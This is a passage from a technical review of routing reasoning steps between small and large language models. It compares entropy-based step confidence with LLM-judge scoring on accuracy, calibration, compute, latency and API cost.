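|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy at any token | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |
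| Largest rise between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Average entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |

Hard questions could produce both high entropy and wrong answers, so entropy might reflect a question's difficulty rather than whether a response is correct. To rule this out, Ding and colleagues also compared responses to the same question. Wrong responses had higher average entropy than right ones on 88% of the 463 questions that had both, and the mean increase was about 112%. Some of the wrong responses may have been off topic or lacked an answer in the required format, and those are probably easier to detect than a neat solution with one algebra mistake.

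In the same data, wrong responses had higher entropy on questions that the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions that it usually got wrong. Occasional mistakes therefore tend to look uncertain, while mistakes that the model makes nearly every time tend to look confident. This is a problem for routing because entropy is less likely to reveal the repeated mistakes, which need a large model, than the occasional ones, which the small model could often fix by trying again.

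This may explain why Kim and colleagues got a different result on AIME24. They plotted token entropy over the course of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Ding and colleagues used, and by Qwen3-14B-Base. Entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. Each model solves at most 5 of the 30 problems in a single attempt, so nearly all the errors are on problems that the model usually gets wrong. With so few correct solutions, the comparison is also less precise than the one on MATH-500.

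In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They used five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters to compute the average entropy of each step in about 2,500 ProcessBench solutions, in which people had marked the first wrong step. For every model and all four sets of problems, entropy on average fell faster and ended lower in the correct solutions. The decline was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on two of the sets. On the harder problems, those two models' entropy stayed flat or rose slightly in the incorrect solutions.

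One reason for the disagreement may be that the five models had not written the solutions. A model may give a low probability to someone else's mistake, but its own mistakes usually consist of words to which it gave a high probability, because models tend to write likely words. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns might not hold for a model's own text, which is the only text a router's small model scores.

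A router would also struggle to use the shape of an entropy curve. Wei and colleagues rescaled all the curves to the same length before averaging them, which requires knowing where each solution ends. After four steps, a router can't tell whether the small model is halfway through a solution or near the start.

### Tests on single steps

A signal that works moderately well on whole solutions can be almost useless on one step. If step confidences follow a bell curve and are on average 0.3 standard deviations lower in wrong solutions, the confidence of a single step distinguishes wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. Averaging ten independent steps removes much of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.75. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how small differences accumulate over many steps, and a router has to act before that happens.

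It also has to find the wrong step, and most steps in a wrong solution may be fine. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing the first wrong step in each ProcessBench solution with correct steps. They measured how much the average entropy dropped from the step before:

ΔH_t = H_{t−1} − H_t

The drop in entropy over a step distinguished good steps from bad ones at about chance level, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53 across the five models. If good steps resolve uncertainty, their drops should have been larger. This result doesn't cover the level of entropy, which could still be informative.

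Besides the MATH-500 results given earlier, the benchmark in which Ma and colleagues labelled steps with a process reward model includes results on GSM8K, which is easier, and MinervaMATH, which has university and olympiad problems. They also tested two scores, CoE-C and CoE-R, which track how a model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer. The table gives the average AUROC for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

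| Measure for a step | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Change in entropy | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| CoE-C (internal) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CoE-R (internal) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

All the probability-based measures get worse as problems get harder. The change in entropy again does little better than chance. The two formulas that use internal representations don't help much either, although CoE-C holds up slightly better on the hardest problems.

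With an AUROC of 0.59, a router cannot reliably separate correct steps from incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, an entropy threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct steps would also keep 97% of the incorrect ones. The figure is 88% for Llama-3-8B and 93% for Mistral-7B. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but it would also send many correct steps to the large model.

Ma and colleagues improved many of the scores by adjusting each step's value for the steps that follow it. This raised the AUROC of entropy for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 0.575 to 0.662. The adjustment is useful for checking a finished solution, but a router has to make its decision before the later steps exist.

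The same weakness appears with factual errors on medical questions. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect steps that contain a false claim, so the system could look up evidence and rewrite them. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on how the model's internal representations change between layers, and compared it with measures that need no training. Most of the training questions came from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and the rest from the smaller AfriMedQA set. The tests used other MedMCQA questions and the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The table shows the AUROC for detecting false steps.

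| Model | Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.739 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biology | 0.478 | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 0.531 | 0.545 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.793 |

On biology questions, Qwen's false steps had slightly lower entropy than its true ones, so a router that escalated high-entropy steps would have done worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that confidence measures based on a model's output get worse on unfamiliar material. Qwen's results fit that explanation, but Llama's showed the opposite pattern on the same two tests. Entropy and perplexity, unlike the probe, were never trained on MedMCQA, so biology isn't new material for them in the same way. It is safer to conclude that their usefulness depends on the combination of model and subject, and that an operator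 can't predict it without testing.

The probe did better in all four tests, which means the model's internal state held information about errors that the probabilities didn't show. But the probe had the advantage of about 1,200 labelled training questions, and the other measures had none.

### Why some tokens matter more

Most words in a step have little to do with whether it is right. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined an existing method that selects the tokens most relevant to the final answer and multiplies their probabilities. Calibration generally improved when they replaced all those probabilities with a single constant, which made the score depend only on how many tokens the method selected. The exact probabilities therefore seemed to matter less than the number of tokens.

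They went on to count the tokens at which two models strongly disagree, which they call divergent tokens. A second model reads the finished solution, and at each position the method compares its probabilities Q with the first model's probabilities P:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is measured here in bits. It is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and 1 when they have no options in common. If one model gives 0.9 to "50" and 0.1 to "48", and the other gives the reverse, their average gives each number 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both models instead spread their probability evenly over the same four openings at the first word of a step, the entropy would be 2 bits but the divergence would be 0.

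The divergence can therefore stay low when the model is only choosing between wordings, a choice that would mislead a router based on entropy. It can also reveal a confident mistake, as long as the other model doesn't make the same one.

Li and colleagues convert m, the number of divergent tokens, into a confidence of 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05. A second version raises the average token probability to the power m + 4, so each divergent token lowers the score. The table shows averages over eight models and four sets of math problems.

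| Confidence in a whole solution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scores that use every token's probabilities | 0.33–0.42 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Count combined with average probability | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The standard scores rank solutions about as well as entropy did in Ding and colleagues' test, but they are far too high. Counting divergent tokens corrects most of the overconfidence and improves the ranking a little, and combining the count with the probabilities ranks best. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE of the average token probability was almost the same on MATH-500, where the model got 76% of solutions right, as on AIME25, where it got 9% right. This suggests that the ECE samples had similar numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the values might differ on the mixture a router would receive. The tests also cover whole solutions, not single steps.

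Entropy can peak after the choice that caused a mistake, as Ding and colleagues found when using it to decide where to restart a solution. Their method finds the peak, looks back over the five tokens before it for the sharpest rise in entropy, and restarts from a nearby break in the text. Adding these restarts to a method that restarted at random points raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.6% to 77.6%. Part of the gain could come from the extra attempts, but they also report that looking back from the peak helped. A router that keeps earlier steps and calls the stronger model only at the peak may therefore keep the mistake.

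High entropy can also mark a point where the model is checking its work. Kim and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" tend to have lower probabilities and higher entropies than other tokens. They then had GPT-5 examine places where four reasoning models expressed doubt without having found an obvious contradiction. The reasoning was wrong in only about 24% of these cases, so a router that escalated every such step would often send sound reasoning to the stronger model. Doubt still helped the models, since adding a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" to failed solutions led to the right answer in around 15% of cases.

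The opposite problem occurs when a solution stops making progress. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B-Base tries to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. It keeps repeating the identity a² + b² + c² = (a + b + c)² − 2(ab + bc + ca) and is still doing so at step 245. The identity is true, and repeated text is easy to predict, so token confidence would probably have been high. A judge that rates usefulness would have had a better chance of detecting that the solution needed help.

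When a question is about a table, the reasoning steps contain table tokens as well as ordinary words. A small model that looks up the wrong row may copy the number there with high confidence, because the digits are already in its input. Ye and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 incorrect steps and classed the entropy of each step's table tokens and ordinary words separately as high or low. In many of the incorrect steps, only one of the two was high, and a single average over all the tokens can hide this.

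### One threshold for several tasks or languages

Even a signal that ranks steps well needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one task may fail on another. In Zhao and colleagues' medical test, the perplexity thresholds selected for Qwen2.5-7B flagged 62% of the false steps on MedMCQA but only 1.4% on biology. Thresholds also vary between models. Li and colleagues count a token as divergent when disagreement exceeds 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3, because models in some families disagree more than models in others. The disagreement of 0.53 over the price of the shirt would count as divergent for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

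*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* is the broadest test, although it routes multiple-choice questions instead of reasoning steps. It paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same family, and ranked questions by the margin between the small model's two most likely answers. The AUROC in the table measures how well a low margin identified questions that the small model got wrong and the larger one got right. The last column compares the accuracy of confidence routing and random routing when each sent half the questions to the larger model.

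| Task | Average AUROC | Gain over random routing, points |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

Confidence was almost useless on the knowledge and reasoning questions, which are the closest of the three to the problems in stepwise routing. The small models got 63 to 86% wrong even among the fifth of these questions on which they were most confident. With half the questions escalated, confidence routing reached 20 to 25% accuracy, while a perfect router could have reached 33 to 36%. The failure might be less severe with a stronger pair of models, because these were very small and got most of the questions wrong.

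In the same experiment, a shared threshold led the router to escalate questions in some languages more often than in others. From a pool of English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu questions, the router escalated the half with the lowest margins. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the escalation rate was 30 percentage points higher for the most escalated language than for the least. Across all nine combinations of task and model family, the router escalated an average of 44% of English questions and 53% of Bangla questions.

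The uneven split gained almost no accuracy, though it could be reasonable because the models did better in English and may have needed less help there. When the router instead escalated half the questions in each language, average accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other three, so the overall average barely changed. The two policies had statistically indistinguishable accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. Setting a separate threshold for each language therefore loses little accuracy, but the operator needs to know each question's language and have enough examples to set the thresholds.

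Routers that transfer poorly to questions about tables use extra computation on them. Ye and colleagues ran several existing routers with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, the routers came close to the large model's accuracy with about 60% of the FLOPs it would need alone, but on questions about tables they needed nearly 80%.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

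Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then go through post-training, which makes them follow instructions or reason better. The first stage rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and the first is right 70% of the time. If a model gives it probability p, the average training loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, may instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

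0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. The model gains by always choosing the likelier answer, even though that answer is still wrong 30% of the time. Practical training methods usually include terms that limit this effect, but the reward itself pushes towards overconfidence.

Reviews of the evidence agree with this account. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training made well-calibrated token probabilities significantly less well calibrated. One explanation it describes is that training on human preferences shifts probability to a favoured answer from others that could be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. It also cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than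 in the same answer from a user. This is a concern for step confidence because the small model always scores its own work.

Training on problems with checkable answers, which is how many reasoning models learn, seems to have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured confidence in whole answers to problems from the 2023 and 2024 AMC contests. Every model it tested had an ECE above 0.3, and this kind of training made the models more overconfident.

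*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that predicts calibrated answers from ordinary next-token training, including fine-tuning on example responses, but makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning. The theory also requires that the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. A chain of thought can break this condition, since reasoning is meant to reach answers that the model couldn't have given immediately. Stepwise routers work on long chains of thought, so they can't rely on this kind of calibration even if their small model has had no reinforcement learning.

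Post-training can also make a model's confidence depend more on a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, and combining its answers to several paraphrases improved calibration little. The chat version was more sensitive to the wording. These models are old, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, a router could send two wordings of the same problem to different models.

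A higher threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too high, but the operator has to recheck the threshold each time a developer retrains the small model. Post-training is a bigger problem if it makes the scores of right and wrong steps more alike, and a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether that has happened.

Using the base model's probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested this by having the base version of a model score the text written by the post-trained version. For the seven models with an available base version, this lowered the ECE of the average token probability only from 0.43 to 0.39. Both versions assign high probabilities to most of the words in a wrong solution, because most of those words are easy to predict from the ones before them.

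## What each signal costs in computation, time, money and access

Both signals are sometimes wrong, so the choice between them also depends on the resources they need. Step confidence takes little extra computation because the small model computes its probabilities anyway, while a judge score requires the large model to read every draft. With confidence routing, though, a large model that takes over partway through a solution must first read what the small model wrote.

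### The expected cost of one step

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations (FLOPs) for each token it processes, whether it reads the token or writes it. Suppose a step has L tokens, the small and large models have N_s and N_l parameters, and the judge reads V new tokens for each rating. If the judge rejects a share r of the drafts, the expected cost of a step is

2N_s L + 2N_l V + r · 2N_l L

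The three terms are for drafting, judging and regeneration. The system pays the first two for every step, including those it rejects.

Pan and colleagues report that SpecReason's judge reads only about 70 new tokens per rating, because it caches its processing of the earlier text. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafts a 60-token step and a 32-billion-parameter model judges it, drafting takes 0.18 trillion operations and judging takes 4.5 trillion. The larger model could have written the step itself with 3.8 trillion.

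Judging needs more arithmetic than rewriting here because the judge reads the draft and a short prompt, which together are longer than the step. Judging could save arithmetic only if the large model's own version were much longer than the draft. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about speculative decoding, which saves no arithmetic because the large model still processes every drafted token.

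In confidence routing, the system escalates a share e of the steps, and the expected cost is

(1 − e) · 2N_s L + e · 2N_l L + (1 − e) · 2N_l L

The first two terms cover writing. The third covers late prefill, in which the large model reads the steps the small model has written since the large model's last turn. The second and third terms add up to 2N_l L, the arithmetic the large model would need to write every step itself. Confidence routing therefore saves arithmetic only on the small model's steps that the large model never reads, which are those after the large model's last turn and those in problems where the system never calls it.

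The table applies both formulas to the example, with 30% of steps going to the large model. It assumes that the large model eventually reads every step, and it leaves out the small model's reading, which adds little to the total.

| Cost of an average step | Large model alone | Draft, then judge | Confidence routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations, written tokens only | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
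| Trillions of operations, all tokens | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Seconds | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The times are based on measurements in *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) for models of these two sizes. The small model took 0.036 seconds to write one token, and the large one took 0.09 seconds. The large model read 20 tokens in 0.12 seconds and 250 tokens in 0.15 seconds, so it should take about 0.13 seconds to judge a 60-token step. That agrees with Pan and colleagues' estimate that a judgement takes as long as writing one or two tokens.

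Both routing methods save time in this example, though neither reduces the amount of arithmetic. The graphics card must load all the model's weights from memory for each pass through the model, which takes longer than the arithmetic when there are only a few tokens to process. It loads the weights once to read 70 tokens, but 60 times to write 60 tokens.

This advantage depends on the hardware having arithmetic capacity to spare. A busy server processes many users' requests in the same pass, so the requests share the time spent loading weights and the amount of arithmetic matters more. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that delays PRM checks of reasoning steps so that it can run them in large batches. The system checks more steps per second this way, but each solution may wait longer for its result.

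### How much time judging takes

Lee and colleagues timed the routing decisions on MATH-500. STEER took less than a tenth as long to decide as SpecReason, because fitting two bell curves to a list of scores is much quicker than running a large model.

That large difference affects only a small part of the total time. In the example above, judging takes 0.13 of the 3.9 seconds, so removing it would save only about 3%. Discarded drafts waste more time, an average of 0.65 seconds per step, because the small model takes 2.16 seconds to draft a step and the system discards 30% of the drafts.

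Judging can take a larger share of the time in practice. Liu and He tested a system in which, as in Lookahead Reasoning, a judge compares each draft with the large model's own version. When the large model judged every comparison, the system was 1.42 times as fast as the large model alone. They then had the small model judge first and used the large model only when the small model's verdict probability was below 0.9. If the two checks cost c_s and c_l, and a share α of the cases goes on to the large model, the expected cost of judging is

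c_s + α · c_l

Average accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.5%, while speed rose to 1.68 times that of the large model alone. Total time therefore fell by about 15%, far more than the 3% in the example. Their judge has to read two versions of each step, and their faster graphics cards may reduce writing time more than judging time. The two settings also accepted different drafts, which could explain part of the change.

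### What published figures count

The papers on STEER and on the trained router both estimate computation as 2N operations per token. Si and colleagues specify generated tokens, while Lee and colleagues refer to inference tokens, which could include tokens that a model only reads. Judging by their totals, neither paper seems to count the tokens the judge reads.

On GSM8K, Si and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model working alone uses 0.97 trillion operations per problem, enough to generate about 320 tokens. They report 1.03 trillion for SpecReason with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Reading 320 tokens would take that judge about 4.5 trillion operations, so the reported total can't include the judge's reading. Including it would bring SpecReason's total above the 4.4 trillion operations that the 7-billion-parameter model used alone.

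Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 on MATH-500 have the same gap. The 12-billion-parameter model alone used 19.4 trillion operations per problem, which corresponds to about 800 tokens. SpecReason used 12.3 trillion in total. Even if drafting and rewriting took no computation, that is enough for the large model to read only about 510 tokens, but the 4-billion-parameter drafter writes about 1,000 tokens when it works alone.

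The same counting method would leave out late prefill in STEER. Adding the missing prefill would raise SpecReason's total on every problem, but STEER's only on problems where the large model takes over, so the omission probably favours the judge. It also understates how much computation both methods use relative to the large model alone.

Other papers, including those by Pan and colleagues, Liu and He, and Zeng and colleagues, measure time directly. Measured time includes the judge's reading and late prefill, but it applies to one set of hardware and often to a lightly loaded machine. Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches by estimating speed from operation counts, but they count reading any number of tokens as equal to writing one. This estimates time on an idle machine reasonably well but greatly understates the amount of arithmetic.

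The share of tokens written by the large model also predicts speed poorly. *RelayGen* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests a system in which a 32-billion-parameter model writes by default and a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes over after words that tend to precede easy text. The paper compares this system with R2R, which uses a trained network to choose a model for every token.

| Method | Tokens written by the large model | Speed relative to the large model alone |
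|---|---|---|
| R2R | 19% | 1.30× |
| RelayGen | 70% | 1.29× |

R2R used the large model much less but was hardly any faster. Song and colleagues attribute this to the time spent running the router at every token and switching models so often. The timings come from only five AIME problems, each run five times, but the difference in large-model use is big enough to show that reducing it did not bring a matching speedup. Choosing a model once per step avoids most of this overhead.

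### Discarded drafts

Raising SpecReason's threshold adds time because the large model writes more steps and the system discards more drafts. Zeng and colleagues measured this effect using AIME25 problems, with a small model of 4 billion parameters and a large model of 32 billion.

| Method | Steps written by the large model | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 100% | 220 |
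| SpecReason, threshold 8 | 12% | 169 |
| SpecReason, threshold 9 | 51% | 249 |
| GlimpRouter, threshold 0.9 | 27% | 163 |
| GlimpRouter, threshold 0.6 | 45% | 181 |
| GlimpRouter, threshold 0.01 | 83% | 212 |

SpecReason was slower than the large model alone when about half the steps went to the large model. On the science questions in GPQA, it took 213 seconds with the main settings, compared with 176 for the large model alone. GlimpRouter never discards more than one token, and on AIME25 it was faster than the large model at every threshold tested. On LiveCodeBench, it was 1 to 6% slower than the large model at the two lowest thresholds, where the large model wrote 84 to 91% of the steps.

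The two variants that used the average entropy or perplexity of a whole step have no judge, but they must write a full draft before deciding. On AIME25 they took 178 and 181 seconds, compared with 163 for GlimpRouter, with a similar share of steps going to the large model. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, both took 194 seconds, compared with 160. Discarded drafts are the most likely reason they were slower, though differences in solution length may contribute.

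STEER avoids most of this waste by keeping every draft after the first step, even faulty ones. An operator who wants to replace bad steps must discard some drafts, whichever signal they use.

Operators can also speed up the large model without routing by using speculative decoding. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on AIME25, the large model with speculative decoding took 149 seconds per problem, less than SpecReason or GlimpRouter took without it. With speculative decoding, SpecReason took 140 seconds and GlimpRouter took 130. Routing therefore saved 23 to 26% of the time when no system used speculative decoding, but only 6 to 13% when all of them did. Pan and colleagues found that SpecReason saved 9 to 58% when both it and the large model alone used speculative decoding.

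### Calling the large model late

Late prefill usually takes little time because the large model keeps its cache between turns. In Song and colleagues' system, each model reads only the tokens it hasn't seen. *MixReasoning* (2025) estimates the time added by switching between two modes of one model. If each switch takes as long as writing γ tokens, and there are m tokens between switches, switching adds a fraction γ/m to the total time. With γ = 2 and m = 60, that is about 3%.

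The estimate holds only when the large model has little to read. If the small model writes 6,000 tokens before the system first calls a 32-billion-parameter model, the large model has to perform 384 trillion operations to read them before it can write anything. An A100 graphics card does at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so one card would need more than a second. The user might notice the pause, but it is much shorter than the nine minutes the large model would take to write 6,000 tokens at 0.09 seconds each.

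If the server has deleted the cache to make room for other work, the large model needs more computation and time because it has to read the whole solution again. *JointServe* (2026), which studies how to run several models on limited memory, found that rereading time grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long would take about four times as long to reread. This problem may occur more often when a router calls the large model only occasionally, since an unused cache is a natural one to delete.

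Both signals require enough memory to keep two models loaded, because either model may be needed at any time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model take up 67 gigabytes in total, and each model also needs its own cache. Pan and colleagues put both models on the same graphics cards and divided the cache memory between them in advance. Loading models only when needed would be too slow for stepwise routing. *JointServe* reports that loading a 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.63 seconds, during which the card does no other work. At the same rate, loading a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 2.7 seconds at every switch.

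Translating the small model's cache into a form the large model can use might avoid some of the rereading. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) explains that the computation needed for translation depends on the size of the cache, while the computation needed for rereading grows with the number of parameters the receiving model uses per token. Translation should therefore be most useful when the receiving model is large. In one test with a receiving model that used only 3 billion parameters per token, translation became slower than rereading as the text got longer.

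GlimpRouter always uses the large model to write the final answer, so the large model has to process the entire solution even if the small model wrote all the reasoning. This may be unnecessary. When Song and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write the final answers for 728 solutions with reasoning from Qwen3-32B, all but one matched the large model's answers. However, the large model wrote all the reasoning in that test, so the result might not hold for solutions that combine reasoning from both models.

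### What an API charges

Operators who don't run the large model themselves pay a provider for its input and output tokens. Si and colleagues measured this cost with GPT-4.1-mini as the large model, priced at $0.40 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. Their small model was Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and 7 billion on the other two tests.

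The table shows accuracy and the average API charge per problem in US cents. RSD escalates drafts with low PRM scores, and the last row is the router that Si and colleagues trained.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.2%, 0.029 | 84.8%, 0.131 | 43.0%, 0.336 |
| SpecReason | 94.9%, 0.099 | 80.8%, 0.365 | 26.0%, 0.569 |
| STEER | 94.5%, 0.061 | 84.0%, 0.083 | 30.0%, 0.082 |
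| RSD | 93.5%, 0.009 | 87.1%, 0.033 | 40.2%, 0.293 |
| Trained router | 94.5%, 0.021 | 85.0%, 0.049 | 38.6%, 0.285 |

SpecReason was less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini alone on all three tests and cost more, including 3.4 times as much on GSM8K and 1.7 times as much on OmniMath. STEER cost less than SpecReason on every test, but still twice as much as GPT-4.1-mini alone on GSM8K. STEER did best on MATH-500, where it came within a point of GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy for 63% of the price.

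The high prices come mostly from repeated input. Each API call is separate, so the system must resend the question and all earlier steps each time, and the provider charges for them again. An invented example gives prices close to those measured on GSM8K. The question has 100 tokens, the solution has eight steps of 20 tokens each, and the judging prompt has 100 tokens.

| How the system uses GPT-4.1-mini | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price, cents |
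|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole solution in one call | 100 | 160 | 0.030 |
| Judges eight drafts and accepts them all | 2,320 | 8 | 0.094 |
| Writes the eight steps in separate calls | 1,360 | 160 | 0.080 |

The judge writes only eight digits, but it costs three times as much as a complete answer because it reads the question and the growing solution eight times. Even if the provider charged the lower cached rate for all the repeated text, judging would cost 0.056 cents, nearly twice as much as the complete answer. Writing a replacement for a rejected draft would cost extra.

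The last row shows why STEER can cost more than the large model alone, even though it uses no judge. Calling the large model separately for each step also resends the earlier text each time. An operator can reduce this by letting the large model write several steps per call, but the system then has fewer chances to return to the small model.

If a judge rereads the earlier steps each time it assesses a new one, the charge for that rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At GPT-4.1-mini's prices, reading four tokens costs as much as writing one, so a judgement with more than 240 tokens of input costs more than writing a 60-token step within one continuous answer. At the cached rate, the limit is 960 tokens. Long reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so a judge would pass either limit early in the solution.

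SpecReason's relative cost was nonetheless lowest on OmniMath, the hardest test, probably because GPT-4.1-mini's own solutions were much longer there. GPT-4.1-mini's price implies about 2,000 tokens per problem, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote fewer than 1,000 when working alone.

On OmniMath, STEER cost a quarter as much as GPT-4.1-mini but scored 30.0% to GPT-4.1-mini's 43.0%. The same small model scored 28.2% by itself in Si and colleagues' other experiment, so STEER got little benefit from the stronger model. SpecReason cost more than GPT-4.1-mini but scored below the small model alone.

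These results don't show how well STEER would work with full access to both models. Si and colleagues had no raw logits from GPT-4.1-mini, and the two models formatted their output differently, which was a particular problem on OmniMath. They also report only one threshold for each method, so a different threshold might give STEER a better balance of accuracy and price.

The charges in the table also leave out everything the operator runs locally, including the small model and the PRM that scores every draft for RSD. An operator who rents graphics cards would pay for both. GPT-4.1-mini is several generations old, so current prices will differ, but repeated input will still add to the cost wherever providers charge for it on each call.

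Judging through an API can also be slow. Pan and colleagues estimate that judging a step takes as long as generating one or two tokens, but this applies when the large model runs on the operator's own hardware with its cache ready. If each API call adds half a second of network delay and queueing, judging 100 steps adds 50 seconds.

### Access to logits and text

An LLM judge works with any model that accepts a prompt and returns text, but confidence routing needs token probabilities, which some APIs don't provide.

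| Method | Needed from the small model | Needed from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| SpecReason | Text | Text |
| GlimpRouter | Text and all probabilities at each step's first token | Text |
| STEER | Text and raw logits | Text and raw logits |

The small model's logits are usually easy to get, because small models with public weights can run on the operator's own hardware. STEER also needs the large model's logits, since it scores that model's steps to decide when to return to the small one. A router doesn't need them if it always returns to the small model after one step, as TRIM does. GlimpRouter checks the small model's entropy at the start of every step, so it can use a large model that returns only text.

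An API that returns only a few log-probabilities, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4.1-mini, doesn't return enough to calculate STEER's score. What an API returns can differ by provider and model and can change over time, so an operator needs to check the documentation for the exact model before choosing a method that relies on these values.

Both signals also depend on whether the large model can continue a solution that another model started. This is simple when the operator runs both models, but harder with an API that hides the model's reasoning or doesn't let the caller supply the beginning of a response. The system can still send the partial solution in a prompt and request the next step, but the large model may restart the problem or write in a different format.

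## Direct comparisons of judges and token confidence

Several papers compare a judge with a confidence signal on the same models and problems, and confidence does better in most of them. But the systems they compare usually differ in more than their signal, so one can do better for other reasons.

### STEER against a judge

Lee and colleagues used six benchmarks to compare STEER with a judge that follows SpecReason's design. Three were mathematical (MATH-500, Omni-MATH, and the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025). The others were ACPBench (planning), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts) and KOR-Bench (ciphers, counterfactuals and logic).

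The experiments used two pairs of models on each benchmark, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. The Qwen2.5 models were the mathematical version for the first three benchmarks and the general version for the rest. All of these models write much shorter solutions than reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, the larger Qwen model's computation corresponds to about 650 tokens per problem.

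The table gives average accuracy and trillions of operations per problem.

| Models and tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | Judge | STEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, mathematics | 36.2%, 10.8 | 44.9%, 29.4 | 41.4%, 24.2 | 44.9%, 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, mathematics | 35.3%, 2.5 | 38.7%, 13.1 | 38.5%, 12.0 | 39.3%, 8.1 |
| Gemma 3, other reasoning | 47.8%, 3.1 | 63.4%, 8.8 | 56.6%, 8.1 | 58.0%, 6.1 |
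| Qwen2.5, other reasoning | 27.9%, 1.0 | 54.0%, 5.2 | 43.2%, 4.1 | 45.5%, 3.6 |

STEER was more accurate than the judge in every row and used less computation. On individual benchmarks, it was more accurate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, tied with the judge at 10.0% on AIME with Qwen, and trailed it by 54.8% to 55.2% on MuSiQue with Gemma. STEER used more computation only on MATH-500 with Gemma, where it also had its largest lead, 85.8% to 79.8%.

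Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting a model for a score is worse than using its logits for trading accuracy against cost.

### Comparison with a coin toss

A fair test of either signal needs a comparison with random routing. In a simple version, the router picks one of the two models at random, with fixed probabilities, to write the whole solution to each question. On a plot of accuracy against cost, this router falls on the straight line between the two models.

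With Gemma on mathematics, for example, the judge used 24.2 trillion operations, which is 72% of the way from the small model's total to the large model's. Sending 72% of the questions to the large model and the rest to the small one would use the same compute and score about 36.2 + 0.72 × 8.7, or 42.5%. The judge scored 41.4%, about a point less. The table gives this difference in percentage points for both systems.

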